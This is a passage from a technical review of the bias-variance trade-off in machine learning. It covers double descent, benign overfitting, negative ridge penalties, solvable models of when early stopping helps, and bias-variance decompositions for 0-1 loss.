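| γ < 1 | 0 | σ²γ/(1 − γ) |
| γ > 1 | r²(1 − 1/γ) | σ²/(γ − 1) |

Below γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, and its variance exceeds the classical σ²p/n because the test inputs are new. As γ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit. With as many weights as examples there is only one exact fit, and the training inputs hardly vary along some directions, so fitting the noise there takes very large weights. Past γ = 1 there are many exact fits, and the smallest of them shrinks as weights are added because the model can spread the same labels over more weights. The bias arises because the training inputs span only n of the p directions, and gradient descent leaves the weights at zero in the others.

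These formulas produce model-wise double descent, meaning double descent as the model grows. The comparison below shows the effect of under-fitting in the over-parameterised range by setting interpolation against ridge regression with the best penalty, for r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. Hastie and colleagues show that the best λ is σ²γ/r². This agrees with the best penalty for a single direction in Hoerl and Kennard's analysis when the signal is spread evenly over all directions. The errors below exclude the unavoidable σ².

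| γ | Interpolation: squared bias | Variance | Total | Best ridge: squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.063 | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.034 | 0.846 |

In every row the penalty adds some bias and removes a larger amount of variance, as the classical explanation requires. But it reduces the error by 84 per cent at γ = 1.1, 15 per cent at γ = 2 and only 2 per cent at γ = 5, because the extra weights have already removed most of the variance that a penalty could remove. The large model still predicts poorly. Its error at γ = 5 is 0.863, which is not much lower than the error of 1 from predicting zero every time.

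The same table also shows how error changes with the amount of data when the number of weights is fixed. Without a penalty, a model with 1,000 weights has an error of 0.75 with 500 examples and 2.59 with 909, so more data makes it much worse. With the best penalty, the error falls from 0.64 to 0.43. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) finds that, in a certain sense, more data never hurts ridge regression with the best penalty. A practitioner can find that penalty without knowing r² or σ². Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a model trained on all the others, does as well as the best λ in the limit of large n and p.

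Like the early-stopping formulas, these results apply most closely to neural networks whose weights barely change during training. Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolating model behaves.

### Spreading noise over weak directions

In the isotropic model, variance becomes small only when the model misses most of the signal, because every direction matters equally. When some directions matter more than others, a model can keep the signal and fit the noise in the training data exactly, with little effect on its predictions for new data. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which this happens.

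Suppose there are 100 training examples, with five strong features and ten million weak ones. Each strong feature has variance 1 and true weight 1. Each weak feature has variance one millionth and true weight zero. The weak features are useless for prediction, but together they identify each training example. Their variances sum to 10, so one example's weak features have a squared length of about 10, and they have almost no correlation with those of any other example. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the weak weights to correct the prediction at one training input while leaving predictions elsewhere almost unchanged.

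The minimum-norm solution gives the strong features almost the same weights as ridge regression on those features alone, with λ equal to the summed variance of the weak features divided by n, here 10/100 = 0.1. The weak features then fit the error that remains at each training input. At a new input, the weak features match no training example and add only about σ²/100,000 to the error.

An interpolating model can therefore contain an under-fitted one. The strong weights are about 9 per cent smaller than their least-squares values, but the training error is zero and so doesn't show this shrinkage. With σ² = 1, the excess error is about 0.08, half of it squared bias and half variance.

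Bartlett and colleagues turn this idea into exact conditions. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along each direction. For the directions that remain after the strongest k, they define two "effective ranks":

r_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …) / s_{k+1}

R_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …)² / (s²_{k+1} + s²_{k+2} + …)

If m equally strong directions remain, both are equal to m. If the remaining directions are unequal, both are smaller than their number. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. The error caused by label noise is then, up to constant factors,

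σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The first term is the usual least-squares variance from fitting k* strong directions. The second is the variance that noise in the weak directions adds to new predictions. In the example k* is 5 and R₅ is ten million, which gives 0.05σ² plus 0.00001σ². Overfitting is benign if both terms and r₀/n go to zero as n grows. The condition on r₀ keeps the total variance of the inputs small enough, relative to n, to preserve the strong part of the signal. In the example r₀/n is 0.15. With isotropic features r₀ equals p, so interpolation makes r₀/n larger than 1 and the condition always fails.

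Benign overfitting requires narrow conditions when the variances follow one fixed pattern over infinitely many directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the variances fall as k^(−α) times a power of a logarithm, overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and the logarithmic factor shrinks just fast enough to keep their sum finite. Benign overfitting occurs much more widely when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than n. Adding the same small variance to very many directions, as in the example, is then enough even if the original variances fall exponentially.

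In many problems, interpolation does some harm but is not ruinous. If the variances fall as 1/k², r_k is close to k, so k* grows in proportion to n and the noise term never goes to zero. Curth cites Mallinar and colleagues (2022), who called interpolation "benign" if its error approaches the best possible, "tempered" if it settles at a finite but higher level, and "catastrophic" if it grows without limit. One-nearest-neighbour prediction is tempered. As data accumulate, the nearest example gets closer and the bias disappears, but each prediction still copies the noise of one label, so the expected test error settles at 2σ².

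When overfitting is benign, the variance of an interpolating model goes to zero as the dataset grows, so under-fitting helps less and less. If it is tempered instead, a fixed share of the noise stays in the predictions, and averaging over more neighbours or adding a penalty can still remove it, however large the dataset.

All of this relies on the minimum-norm solution, and other training procedures can produce different exact fits. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies different measures of weight size. When the measure is the sum of the weights' absolute values, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the inputs are normally distributed. For deep networks, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes working out what training keeps small as a challenging puzzle.

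### When the best ridge penalty is zero or negative

If weak features already act as a ridge penalty, adding a second one can shrink the strong weights too much. In the example, the best penalty for the five strong features alone is σ²/n divided by the squared true weight, or 0.01 when σ² = 1. The weak features already contribute 0.1. The best penalty to add is the difference:

| Noise variance σ² | Best total penalty | From the weak features | Best added penalty |
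|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives the same subtraction for the general case. With little label noise, the interpolating model already fits the important features too loosely, and any positive penalty makes it worse. With σ² = 10, interpolation happens to be best despite the heavy noise. Ordinary under-fitting helps only in the last row.

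A negative penalty favours large weights. Adding a penalty of −0.09 in the first row returns the strong weights almost to their least-squares values and reduces the excess error from about 0.08 to 0.05. The weak features then contribute about ten times the correction that an exact fit needs at each training input. Training error therefore rises, as it does with a positive penalty, but the predictions overshoot the labels instead of falling short of them. The negative penalty helps only because the weak features have so little effect on new predictions. If they were fewer and stronger, the overshoot would add to the test error.

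Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez drew attention to this effect in 2020. They observed a negative best penalty on real data, as *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* recounts. Tsigler and Bartlett, in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, later gave general conditions under which the best penalty is negative. The signal usually has to line up with the directions in which the inputs vary most. Hastie and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large n and p, interpolation is never the best point on the ridge path when the signal is spread evenly over all directions.

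Their latent-space model shows how such an alignment can arise. A few hidden variables determine the label, and the regression uses many features, each a noisy measurement of those variables. Adding features averages out the measurement noise. When p is much larger than n, the best positive penalty shrinks to zero even though the labels are noisy. The measurement noise adds nearly the same amount to every example's similarity with itself, which is what a ridge penalty does. Hastie and colleagues considered only positive penalties, and the subtraction rule suggests that the true optimum in this model may be negative.

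Some evidence goes beyond fixed linear features. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, found that a vanishing or negative penalty can help certain two-layer neural networks. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks without nonlinearities after one gradient step. Ridge regression on the features learned in that step multiplies the original ridge predictions by a constant of at least 1, which undoes some of the shrinkage. This lowers bias and raises variance, the reverse of what a small ridge penalty does. It can beat every ordinary ridge penalty if the inputs vary strongly along a direction that matters for the labels, but it never beats the best one when the inputs are isotropic.

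The bias-variance trade-off still applies in all these cases. The best amount of under-fitting is zero because the variance is already low, and further shrinkage would increase the error from bias more than it would reduce the error from variance.

### Which source of randomness causes the peak

The linear model above starts with its weights at zero, so its predictions depend only on the training data. A neural network's predictions also depend on its random starting weights, and *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) separates their effect from that of the data. The paper analyses random-feature regression, in which a network's hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output layer is trained. Widening this network leaves the data unchanged, whereas adding a weight in plain linear regression means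 adding an input feature, which changes the problem.

They divide the variance among the sampled training inputs, the starting weights, the label noise and the interactions between these sources. The variance due to one source is what remains after averaging the predictions over the other two. An interaction is the variance that two or three sources produce together beyond what they produce separately.

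A prediction's variance can come entirely from the interaction between the training data and the starting weights. Suppose the prediction equals a × b, where the training data determine whether a is +1 or −1 and the starting weights determine whether b is +1 or −1, each with equal chance. The prediction's variance is 1. But its average over starting weights is zero for every training set, and its average over training sets is zero for every choice of starting weights, so neither source contributes any variance on its own.

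Older ways of splitting the variance add this interaction to whichever source comes second. Neal and co-authors split the variance into a part "due to sampling" and a part "due to optimization", meaning the starting weights. In the example those parts would be 0 and 1, and taking the sources in the other order would swap them. Adlam and Pennington show that the order can change the explanation of the double-descent peak, which is attributed to the starting weights under one order and to the data under the other. Under a third convention, which averages over label noise alone, the bias itself goes to infinity at the peak.

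In the symmetric split, only two terms grow without limit where the network first becomes able to interpolate: the interaction between training inputs and starting weights, and the three-way interaction of both with label noise. The first exists even with clean labels, so label noise makes the peak worse but isn't necessary for it. Label noise contributes nothing on its own or through its interaction with the starting weights alone.

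This explains why ensembles remove the peak. Averaging k networks trained on the same data from different starting weights divides every term that involves those weights by k, including both runaway terms. Averaging over k separate training sets also divides both by k, since both involve the training inputs. Adlam and Pennington's simulations with 16,384 examples matched these predictions. For the same number of trained networks, varying the starting weights was usually more efficient for narrow networks, and varying the training sets was usually more efficient for wide ones. Varying the training sets requires fresh data, though, which ordinary bagging only imitates by resampling one dataset.

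An ensemble near the peak thus removes much of the variance that early stopping or a penalty would have, so under-fitting has less variance left to reduce. Ensembling would not help in the linear model of Hastie and colleagues, because every run from zero on the same data reaches the same weights. The peak in that model comes from label noise interacting with the sampled inputs.

Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs constant, which is called fixed design. In random design, where the inputs also vary, the weights average 1/γ times their true values, and squared bias is r²(1 − 1/γ)². At γ = 2, with the earlier numbers, switching to random design lowers squared bias from 0.50 to 0.25 and raises variance from 0.25 to 0.50. The best ridge penalty then raises squared bias from 0.25 to 0.41 and cuts variance from 0.50 to 0.23, so variance explains an even larger part of the benefit than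 in fixed design.

### Does double descent refute the trade-off?

Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal brought double descent to wide attention in 2019 by proposing that the classical U-shaped curve is only the left half of a longer one. Neal argues against a universal trade-off because both bias and variance can fall as a network gets wider. According to Adlam and Pennington, Geman and colleagues had already found in 1992 that the variance of simple networks eventually falls with width, but treated this as a quirk of the optimisation.

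In the isotropic formulas, adding weights past γ = 1 lowers variance, so larger models do not always have higher variance. But squared bias rises from 0.50 at γ = 2 to 0.80 at γ = 5, so bias and variance still move in opposite directions as the model grows.

Stronger support comes from models in which extra parameters bring better features. Adlam and Pennington prove that, for random features without a penalty, bias never rises with width and variance falls again past the peak, so there is no trade-off in widening the model beyond that point. The latent-space formulas give a similar result. With 20 examples per hidden variable and labels that contain no noise of their own, increasing γ from 2 to 10 reduces squared bias from about 0.026 to 0.007 and variance from about 0.026 to 0.001. The bias here includes error due to information about the hidden variables that is missing from the features.

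Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reply that counting parameters lumps together different ways of making a model larger. In the decision-tree experiment, Belkin and co-authors first added parameters by growing one tree. When that tree could grow no further, they added more by averaging over more trees. The second descent starts exactly at this switch, and Curth and colleagues could move the peak, or remove it, by switching earlier.

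Linear regression has a less obvious switch at p = n. Curth and colleagues prove that a minimum-norm fit is equivalent to compressing the p features into n combinations without using the labels, then fitting those combinations by ordinary least squares. Past p = n, new features improve the combinations but don't increase their number. They produced curves with several peaks, including peaks well away from p = n, by alternating between fitting more combinations and supplying more raw features.

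They propose counting the "effective parameters" that a model uses at new inputs. For a linear model, this count divided by n is the variance due to label noise divided by σ². Call it e. In the isotropic model past the peak, e = 1/(γ − 1), and substituting this into the error formula gives

excess error = r²/(1 + e) + σ²e

This is the classical U-shaped curve. As e rises, squared bias falls and variance grows, and when r is larger than σ their sum is smallest at e = r/σ − 1. With the earlier numbers, the minimum is at e = 1, or γ = 2. Adding weights lowers e, so the second descent follows this curve from right to left.

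The formula supports the claim by Curth and colleagues, with two reservations. First, variance rises with e by definition, so the only finding is that bias falls as e rises. Second, the measure does not put all models on one curve, since e is 1 at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 2 but the excess errors are 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. Curth and colleagues also studied only trees, boosting and linear regression, and left deep networks as an open question.

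Curth's 2024 note resolves the conflict differently. Classical statistics often measured error at the training inputs, where every interpolating model has the same error, so a second descent is impossible there. In a simulation with 100 examples, that error stayed flat once the number of features passed 100, while error at new inputs fell. This explains well why statisticians rarely saw double descent, but it does less to defend the trade-off as advice for neural networks, which people judge by their predictions at new inputs.

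Wilson argues that neither double descent nor benign overfitting is special to neural networks, and reproduces both with simple models. One is a 150th-order polynomial that describes structured data reasonably well but can also fit pure noise perfectly. In Wilson's account, generalisation depends on which solutions a model favours, and a larger model can favour simple ones more strongly. Wilson measures this with "effective dimensionality", roughly the number of directions in the weights that the data determine, and reports that it closely tracks the second descent in both a deep network and a linear random-feature model. Curth and colleagues disagree about the linear case, saying that effective dimensionality doesn't fall there once p exceeds n.

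Wilson also uses an older bound that doesn't involve bias or variance. For errors between 0 and 1, the expected test error is, with high probability, at most the training error plus about √(0.35K/n), where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained model and n is the number of training examples. A network that compresses to 20,000 bits after training on a million examples would have a test error at most about 0.08 above its training error, however many weights it had. Under-fitting could still lower this bound if it shortened the description enough to outweigh the higher training error.

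## Solvable models of the whole training run: when is it best to stop before a perfect fit?

An interpolating model can predict well even if it predicted better earlier in training. Results on benign overfitting do not rule this out, because they compare only the finished model with the best possible predictor. Nor does poor performance at interpolation prove that stopping early would have helped, since every earlier version of the model may have been worse. Determining whether early stopping helps requires the test error throughout training, which theorists can now calculate for a few simplified models. In one kernel model, whether to stop early depends on the kernel and the amount of label noise. In a two-layer network that learns its own features, training to interpolation usually gives a higher test error than stopping earlier.

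### A kernel that learns a rule and memorises exceptions

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, calculate how test error changes as a kernel model trains on partly random labels. The inputs are random points in d dimensions, all at the same distance from the origin. A hidden direction splits them into two classes, +1 and −1, and most training labels follow this rule. The rest, a fraction ε, are coin flips, so about half of them are wrong. The model trains on squared error by gradient descent with very small steps. Its test error is the share of new inputs it misclassifies, measured against the rule without label noise.

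The kernel is a smooth function of x·x′/d, which equals 1 when the two inputs are the same. Two different random inputs in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so for them x·x′/d is close to zero, and only the function's value and slope at zero matter. The value at zero turns out to have no effect on the errors. The similarity between two training inputs then comes down to

μ₁² × (x·x′/d), plus μ⋆² if x and x′ are the same example

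where μ₁² is the slope at zero and μ⋆² is what the function's higher-order terms add when x·x′/d is 1. The μ₁ part lets the model learn the rule. The μ⋆ part lets it adjust the prediction at one training input without changing the others, which is how it memorises random labels. A new input never coincides with a training input, so the μ⋆ part adds nothing directly to a test prediction.

It still has an indirect effect, the same one that weak features had in the previous section. By absorbing part of every label, it leaves less for the rule-learning part to fit. Along a direction in which the training inputs have strength s, the shrinking factor at (rescaled) time τ is

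s/(s + b) × (1 − e^(−τ(s + b))), with b = μ⋆²/μ₁²

As training continues, the exponential shrinks to zero and the factor approaches s/(s + b), the factor for ridge regression with penalty b. The finished model fits every training label exactly, but on new inputs it predicts like a ridge regression.

### The condition for stopping early

The best penalty for this task is the ratio of noise to signal in the labels, as it was for ordinary ridge regression. A linear score can account for a share a² = 2(1 − ε)²/π of the variance in the labels, and the remainder behaves like noise. The best penalty is therefore

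(1 − a²)/a² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

If the kernel's own b is smaller than this, the finished model shrinks too little, and stopping early can supply some of the missing shrinkage. If b is equal or larger, stopping would add shrinkage to a model that already has enough. An explicit ridge penalty λ counts as extra μ⋆². Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that stopping early helps exactly when

μ₁ > c(ε) √(μ⋆² + λ), with c(ε) = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

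The proof concerns the weakest directions, which gradient descent fits last. When λ is zero, the noise that a direction adds to predictions near the end of training, per unit of signal, is proportional to (s + β)/(s + b), where β is the best penalty. If b is below β, this ratio is highest for the weakest directions, so the model learns the noisiest directions last and test error rises before training ends. If b is above β, the order reverses and test error falls until the model interpolates the data. Test error also falls until interpolation if b equals β, because the ratio is then the same for every direction and continued training evens out their factors.

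More label noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. The threshold c(ε) is 1.03 when 10 per cent of the labels are random and 0.44 when half of them are. Early stopping can help even with no random labels, where the threshold is 1.32, because a linear score cannot reproduce labels that are all exactly +1 or −1, and the misfit acts as noise. The threshold does not depend on the number of examples per dimension or the size of the random starting weights.

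The width of a standard Gaussian kernel alone can determine whether stopping early helps. On these inputs the kernel is exp(−η(1 − x·x′/d)), so a larger η makes it narrower. At η = 1, the condition implies that stopping early helps once about 4 per cent of the labels are random. At η = 2, about 30 per cent must be random, because the narrower kernel has a larger μ⋆ part relative to its μ₁ part.

### Three kinds of kernel and a worked case

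Boncoraglio and Zdeborová call kernels above the threshold "rule-dominated". With these kernels, test error falls to a minimum, then rises as the model memorises the random labels. With "fact-dominated" kernels, below the threshold, test error falls until interpolation, but the finished model has shrunk the rule too much and another kernel would do better. The critical kernel lies between the two, and its own b is exactly the best penalty.

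They describe each kernel by an angle γ = arctan(μ₁/μ⋆), which is unrelated to the previous section's γ, the number of weights per example. At γ = π/5, μ₁ is 0.727 times μ⋆ and b is 1.89, so stopping early helps only if more than about 26.3 per cent of the labels are random. The errors below come from their formulas, with five training examples per input dimension and starting weights of zero.

| Random labels | Best penalty | Kernel's own b | Test error at interpolation | Lowest error for any kernel and stopping time |
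|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 1.89 | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| 26.3% | 1.89 | 1.89 | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 40% | 3.36 | 1.89 | 22.9% | 22.8% |
| 70% | 16.45 | 1.89 | 34.7% | 34.3% |

With 10 per cent random labels, the kernel already shrinks too much, and stopping early would make that worse. With 40 or 70 per cent, stopping early helps, but by at most the difference between the last two columns. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot the gain for this kernel over a range of noise levels and sample sizes, with contours from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. The threshold is sharp, but which side a problem falls on makes little difference for this kernel.

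The critical kernel has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time, and it reaches that error only at interpolation. A model attains this minimum only if its shrinking factors are proportional to s/(s + β) across all directions. Proportionality is enough because multiplying all predictions by a positive constant does not change the predicted classes. The critical kernel has these factors once training is complete. Stopping early multiplies a kernel's factors by 1 − e^(−τ(s + b)), which varies between directions in a way that prevents them from being proportional to s/(s + β). A rule-dominated kernel therefore has slightly higher test error than the critical kernel, even at its best stopping time. The gap is larger when the starting weights are random, since stopping early leaves some of that randomness in the predictions.

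A rule-dominated kernel can match the critical kernel exactly if it uses the right ridge penalty instead of early stopping. The two models then have the same test error, although only the critical kernel has zero training error. The bias-variance trade-off still determines the best amount of shrinkage, but the critical kernel already shrinks by that amount at a perfect fit, so it doesn't need early stopping.

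The critical kernel depends on ε, which a practitioner would rarely know, so the kernel's width would need tuning on a validation set. The theory also assumes that the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension, which limits the kernel to learning a linear score. Simulations with the full Gaussian kernel in up to 4,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves. The threshold stays the same for correlated inputs if the rule's direction is unrelated to the correlations. It may move if the rule depends mainly on the directions in which the inputs vary most, as seems likely for many real tasks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed the whole training run because large image networks had gained almost nothing from early stopping in experiments, but they do not claim that those networks learn anything like the critical kernel.

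### A network that learns a feature and then loses it

A fixed kernel cannot show what happens when memorising noise changes the features. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies a network in which both layers are trained. The network's output is the average of the activities of its m hidden neurons, each multiplied by a second-layer weight. Each label is a nonlinear function of the input's component along one hidden direction, plus noise. Montanari and Urbani keep the number of examples per weight constant as the network becomes wider. In their main illustration this number is 0.3, or about three weights per example, so the network can fit the noise.

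When the second-layer weights start small, training has three time scales.

| Training time | Training error | Test error | Average size of second-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on the width | Falls | Falls with training error | Stays moderate |
| Longer, but much less than m | Falls slowly | Stays roughly level | Grows |
| About m and beyond | Falls to zero | Rises | Reaches about √m |

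The network finds the hidden direction early. If its neurons suit the nonlinear function, test error then falls to the level of the unavoidable noise in the limit of a very wide network. Overfitting comes much later because small second-layer weights cannot fit noise. A 1996 theorem by Peter Bartlett implies that, to interpolate noise with standard deviation τ, the average size of these weights must be at least a constant times τ√m. These weights grow slowly compared with everything else in the network, and the gap between training and test error becomes substantial only when they approach that size.

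This also explains why wider networks overfit later. Their weights have further to grow, and Montanari and Urbani expect the time this takes to be proportional to m, although their numerical solutions could not establish the exact scaling. They prove a weaker result, that the gap stays small for any training time much shorter than m^(1/4). Making the network 16 times wider would delay overfitting by a factor of 16 by their estimate, but would only double the guaranteed time. In both cases the wider network also has 16 times as many examples for the same input dimension, so neither result compares large and small networks on one dataset.

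As the network starts to interpolate, its hidden neurons' alignment with the direction they had learned falls to about 1/√m, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". They conclude that training to interpolation is generally a mistake and that it is best to stop when the network has learned the feature.

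Unlearning does not fit the classical explanation well. In the linear models, stopping early always adds bias but reduces variance. With unlearning, the alignment changes in the same way on practically every training set in the limit of high dimension, so losing it changes the average prediction and should count as bias. Montanari and Urbani do not calculate bias and variance separately. But if this interpretation is right, stopping early avoids some of both, and there is less of a trade-off than the classical account assumes.

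Their results depend strongly on the starting weights. If the second-layer weights start at a size of about √m, the network never properly learns the hidden direction and does little better than the best linear approximation to the labels. If they start above the level that interpolation requires, the hidden neurons then move a long way to fit the noise, but at right angles to the hidden direction. Training error falls to zero while test error stays level. Stopping before interpolation has no benefit in that case, although the network predicts much worse than one that started with small weights and stopped in time.

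Most of these conclusions come from calculations that replace the network's errors with random functions of the same mean and covariance, a standard approximation in statistical physics. Simulations of real two-layer networks agreed well with the calculations, at least for 200-dimensional inputs. The proofs do not use the approximation, but they cover only the early part of training, so the evidence for the late unlearning comes from calculation and simulation.

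### Errors that cannot reach a test prediction

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, aim to cover any smooth network, including one whose features change. They follow one training run and treat the errors on all the training examples as a single vector. For each direction in the space of such vectors, they calculate the total amount by which training would have reduced the loss along that direction over the whole run. Directions with a positive total form the "signal channel", and those with a total of zero form the "reservoir".

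Suppose a training set contains the same input twice, once with the label +1 and once with −1. The network must give both copies the same prediction. The disagreement between the labels pushes the weights by equal amounts in opposite directions through the two copies, so it never changes the weights or the prediction at any other input. Litman and Guo prove that this holds for the whole reservoir, for any test set and however much the network's features change during training.

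They use this to explain benign overfitting, which they describe as noise that sits in the reservoir at interpolation. But training never reduces errors in the reservoir. In the example, the network can fit the average of the two labels but not their difference, and the training error stays above zero. Noise in the reservoir is harmless because the network has not fitted it. A network that has fitted every noisy label has no noise left in the reservoir, so the reservoir cannot explain why its predictions are still good.

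Fitted noise can be nearly harmless for a different reason, as their formulas for a frozen kernel show. With label noise of variance σ², a fully interpolating model has variance σ² tr(Γ₀), summed over the test inputs. The matrix Γ₀ measures how strongly each fitted direction moves the test predictions compared with the training predictions. If the trace is small, the model can fit all the noise with little effect on its test predictions. Weak features have this effect in benign overfitting, and the μ⋆ part of the kernel has it in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's model.

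For squared error, Litman and Guo divide the error of a test prediction into a bias term, a reservoir term that is always zero, and the effect of label noise in the signal channel. They call this last term the only variance that survives. These names can mislead because the division describes one run with one set of labels. In a network that learns features, different label noise would change the path of training, and therefore the operators that define the bias and noise terms. Some of what they call bias would then vary between training sets and count as variance under the usual definition. With a frozen kernel, this problem disappears, and averaging over the noise gives the familiar fixed-design decomposition.

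#### What suppresses the remaining noise

Litman and Guo argue that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, suppresses much of the noise in the signal channel. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way in every batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time T, whereas random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only like √T. However, the noise in a fixed training set also has a consistent part, because the same wrong labels recur on every pass through the data. Their bound for this part is T/√n, where n is the number of examples. This is smaller than the signal by a factor of √n, but both grow in proportion to T, so longer training does not reduce it relative to the signal.

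The bound also requires that replacing two training examples would change the gradient along a noise direction by only an amount of order 1/n. This is close to assuming that the network generalises, and it is a strong assumption for a network that is memorising individual labels, since its gradients may depend heavily on which examples it was trained on.

Another theorem states that, under squared error, the changes in a network's test predictions are an exact linear function of the changes in its training predictions. This function reproduced the test changes with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of about 17 per cent in an experiment where the tangent kernel drifted by up to 4.8 times its initial size. But finding the function requires knowing how the network responded at the test inputs throughout the run, so the theorem describes generalisation after training and cannot guarantee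 it in advance. Litman and Guo show this themselves by constructing two networks that behave identically on the training data but differ on a new input. They bound the difference for smooth networks, but the bound is useful only if the network is much smoother than the dimension of the data would normally require.

Their theory gives no general stopping time. With a frozen kernel, it gives the classical rule that fitting one more direction helps if the signal in that direction is larger than the noise. For real networks, they propose changing the optimiser instead. Their rule updates a weight only if μ² > v/(B − 1), where μ is the average gradient for that weight over a batch of B examples and v is the variance of the gradient between examples. With 33 examples, an average gradient of 0.1 and a variance of 1, μ² is 0.01 and v/(B − 1) is about 0.031, so the weight does not change. If the variance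 were 0.25, v/(B − 1) would be about 0.008 and the rule would update the weight.

This is a form of under-fitting that works one weight at a time. Litman and Guo tested it on a network that learned to predict a chaotic system from noisy measurements. With AdamW, a standard optimiser, the error on held-out data fell and then rose as the network fitted the measurement noise. With the new rule, the error stayed lower and finished below AdamW's minimum. A similar test on noisy images showed the same pattern. So in these tasks, neither the reservoir nor random batches protected ordinary training from noise.

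### Why the models disagree about stopping

The theories average over different things, and their conclusions about stopping apply to different comparisons.

| | What varies | What stays fixed | Can features change? | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boncoraglio and Zdeborová | Inputs, labels, rule and starting weights | Kernel; examples per input dimension | No | Depends on the kernel and the share of random labels |
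| Montanari and Urbani | Inputs, labels and starting weights | Examples per weight; one hidden direction | Yes | After learning the feature, if weights start small |
| Litman and Guo | Nothing, except label noise in the frozen-kernel formulas | Data, starting weights and path of one run | Yes | No general rule |

The conclusions from the two models that average over training sets also apply to single runs, because the problem is so large that almost every run has the same test error. Litman and Guo's results apply to a single run by construction, but we can infer little from them about what would happen on another training set.

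Boncoraglio and Zdeborová disagree with Montanari and Urbani partly because they assume different amounts of data. In the kernel model, the number of examples per input dimension stays finite, so the model never learns the rule perfectly, and late training can still add useful signal along with noise. In the two-layer network, the number of examples per input dimension grows with the width, which provides enough data to learn a single hidden direction almost perfectly. In the well-matched case, the network reaches the lowest possible error early in training, so further training cannot reduce it.

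The models also differ in how they fit the noise. The kernel can memorise labels from the start, using a separate component from the one that learns the rule. A two-layer network with small starting weights has to develop this ability during training by changing the same neurons that represent the rule. If the starting weights are above the interpolation level, the network can memorise labels from the start, and its test error stays level while it interpolates, much as the kernel's can, but it never learns the feature. None of these theories describes how a network could learn features, keep them and still fit the noise harmlessly. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how the large image networks in their experiments did this.

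## Classification and cross-entropy: what changes when the loss is not squared error

Expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. People usually train neural classifiers on cross-entropy instead, and judge them by the share of wrong answers, known as 0-1 loss. Cross-entropy has an exact sum of the same kind, but 0-1 loss does not, and removing variance can even increase the number of wrong answers.

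### Removing variance can add errors

Suppose a two-class problem has two test inputs whose correct classes are certain. Of the networks trained on different training sets, 70 per cent classify the easy input correctly, but only 30 per cent classify the hard one correctly. If the variance is removed, every network gives the answer that most of them gave before.

| Input | Networks that are right | Error with variance | Error without variance |
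|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hard | 30% | 0.7 | 1 |

The error averaged over the two inputs is 0.5 before and after. If we instead used squared error, with the wrong class coded as 0 and the right one as 1, replacing each network's answer with the average answer would lower the error by 0.21 at both inputs, from 0.3 to 0.09 and from 0.7 to 0.49. But a classifier has to choose a class and can't answer 0.7, and on the hard input most networks choose the wrong class.

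*A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Domingos) builds this effect into its definitions. The "main prediction" at an input is the most common answer among networks trained on different training sets. Bias is 0 if the main prediction is the best possible answer and 1 otherwise. Variance, V, is the share of networks that disagree with the main prediction, which is 0.3 at both inputs above. With two classes and no label noise, the error is V where bias is 0 and 1 − V where bias is 1. Variance therefore raises the error where the main prediction is right and lowers it where the main prediction is wrong. With more classes it lowers the error less, because a network that disagrees with a wrong main prediction may choose another wrong class.

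Label noise can also lower the error. If the hard input's label were wrong 10 per cent of the time, the expected error on that input would be 0.66 instead of 0.70, because networks that give the wrong answer would sometimes match a wrong label.

Domingos defines bias and variance the same way for squared error and 0-1 loss, but under 0-1 loss the expected loss is then no longer a plain sum of noise, bias and variance. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, keep the plain sum and a variance that is never negative. Domingos objects in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* that, under their definitions, even the best possible classifier can have a bias above zero.

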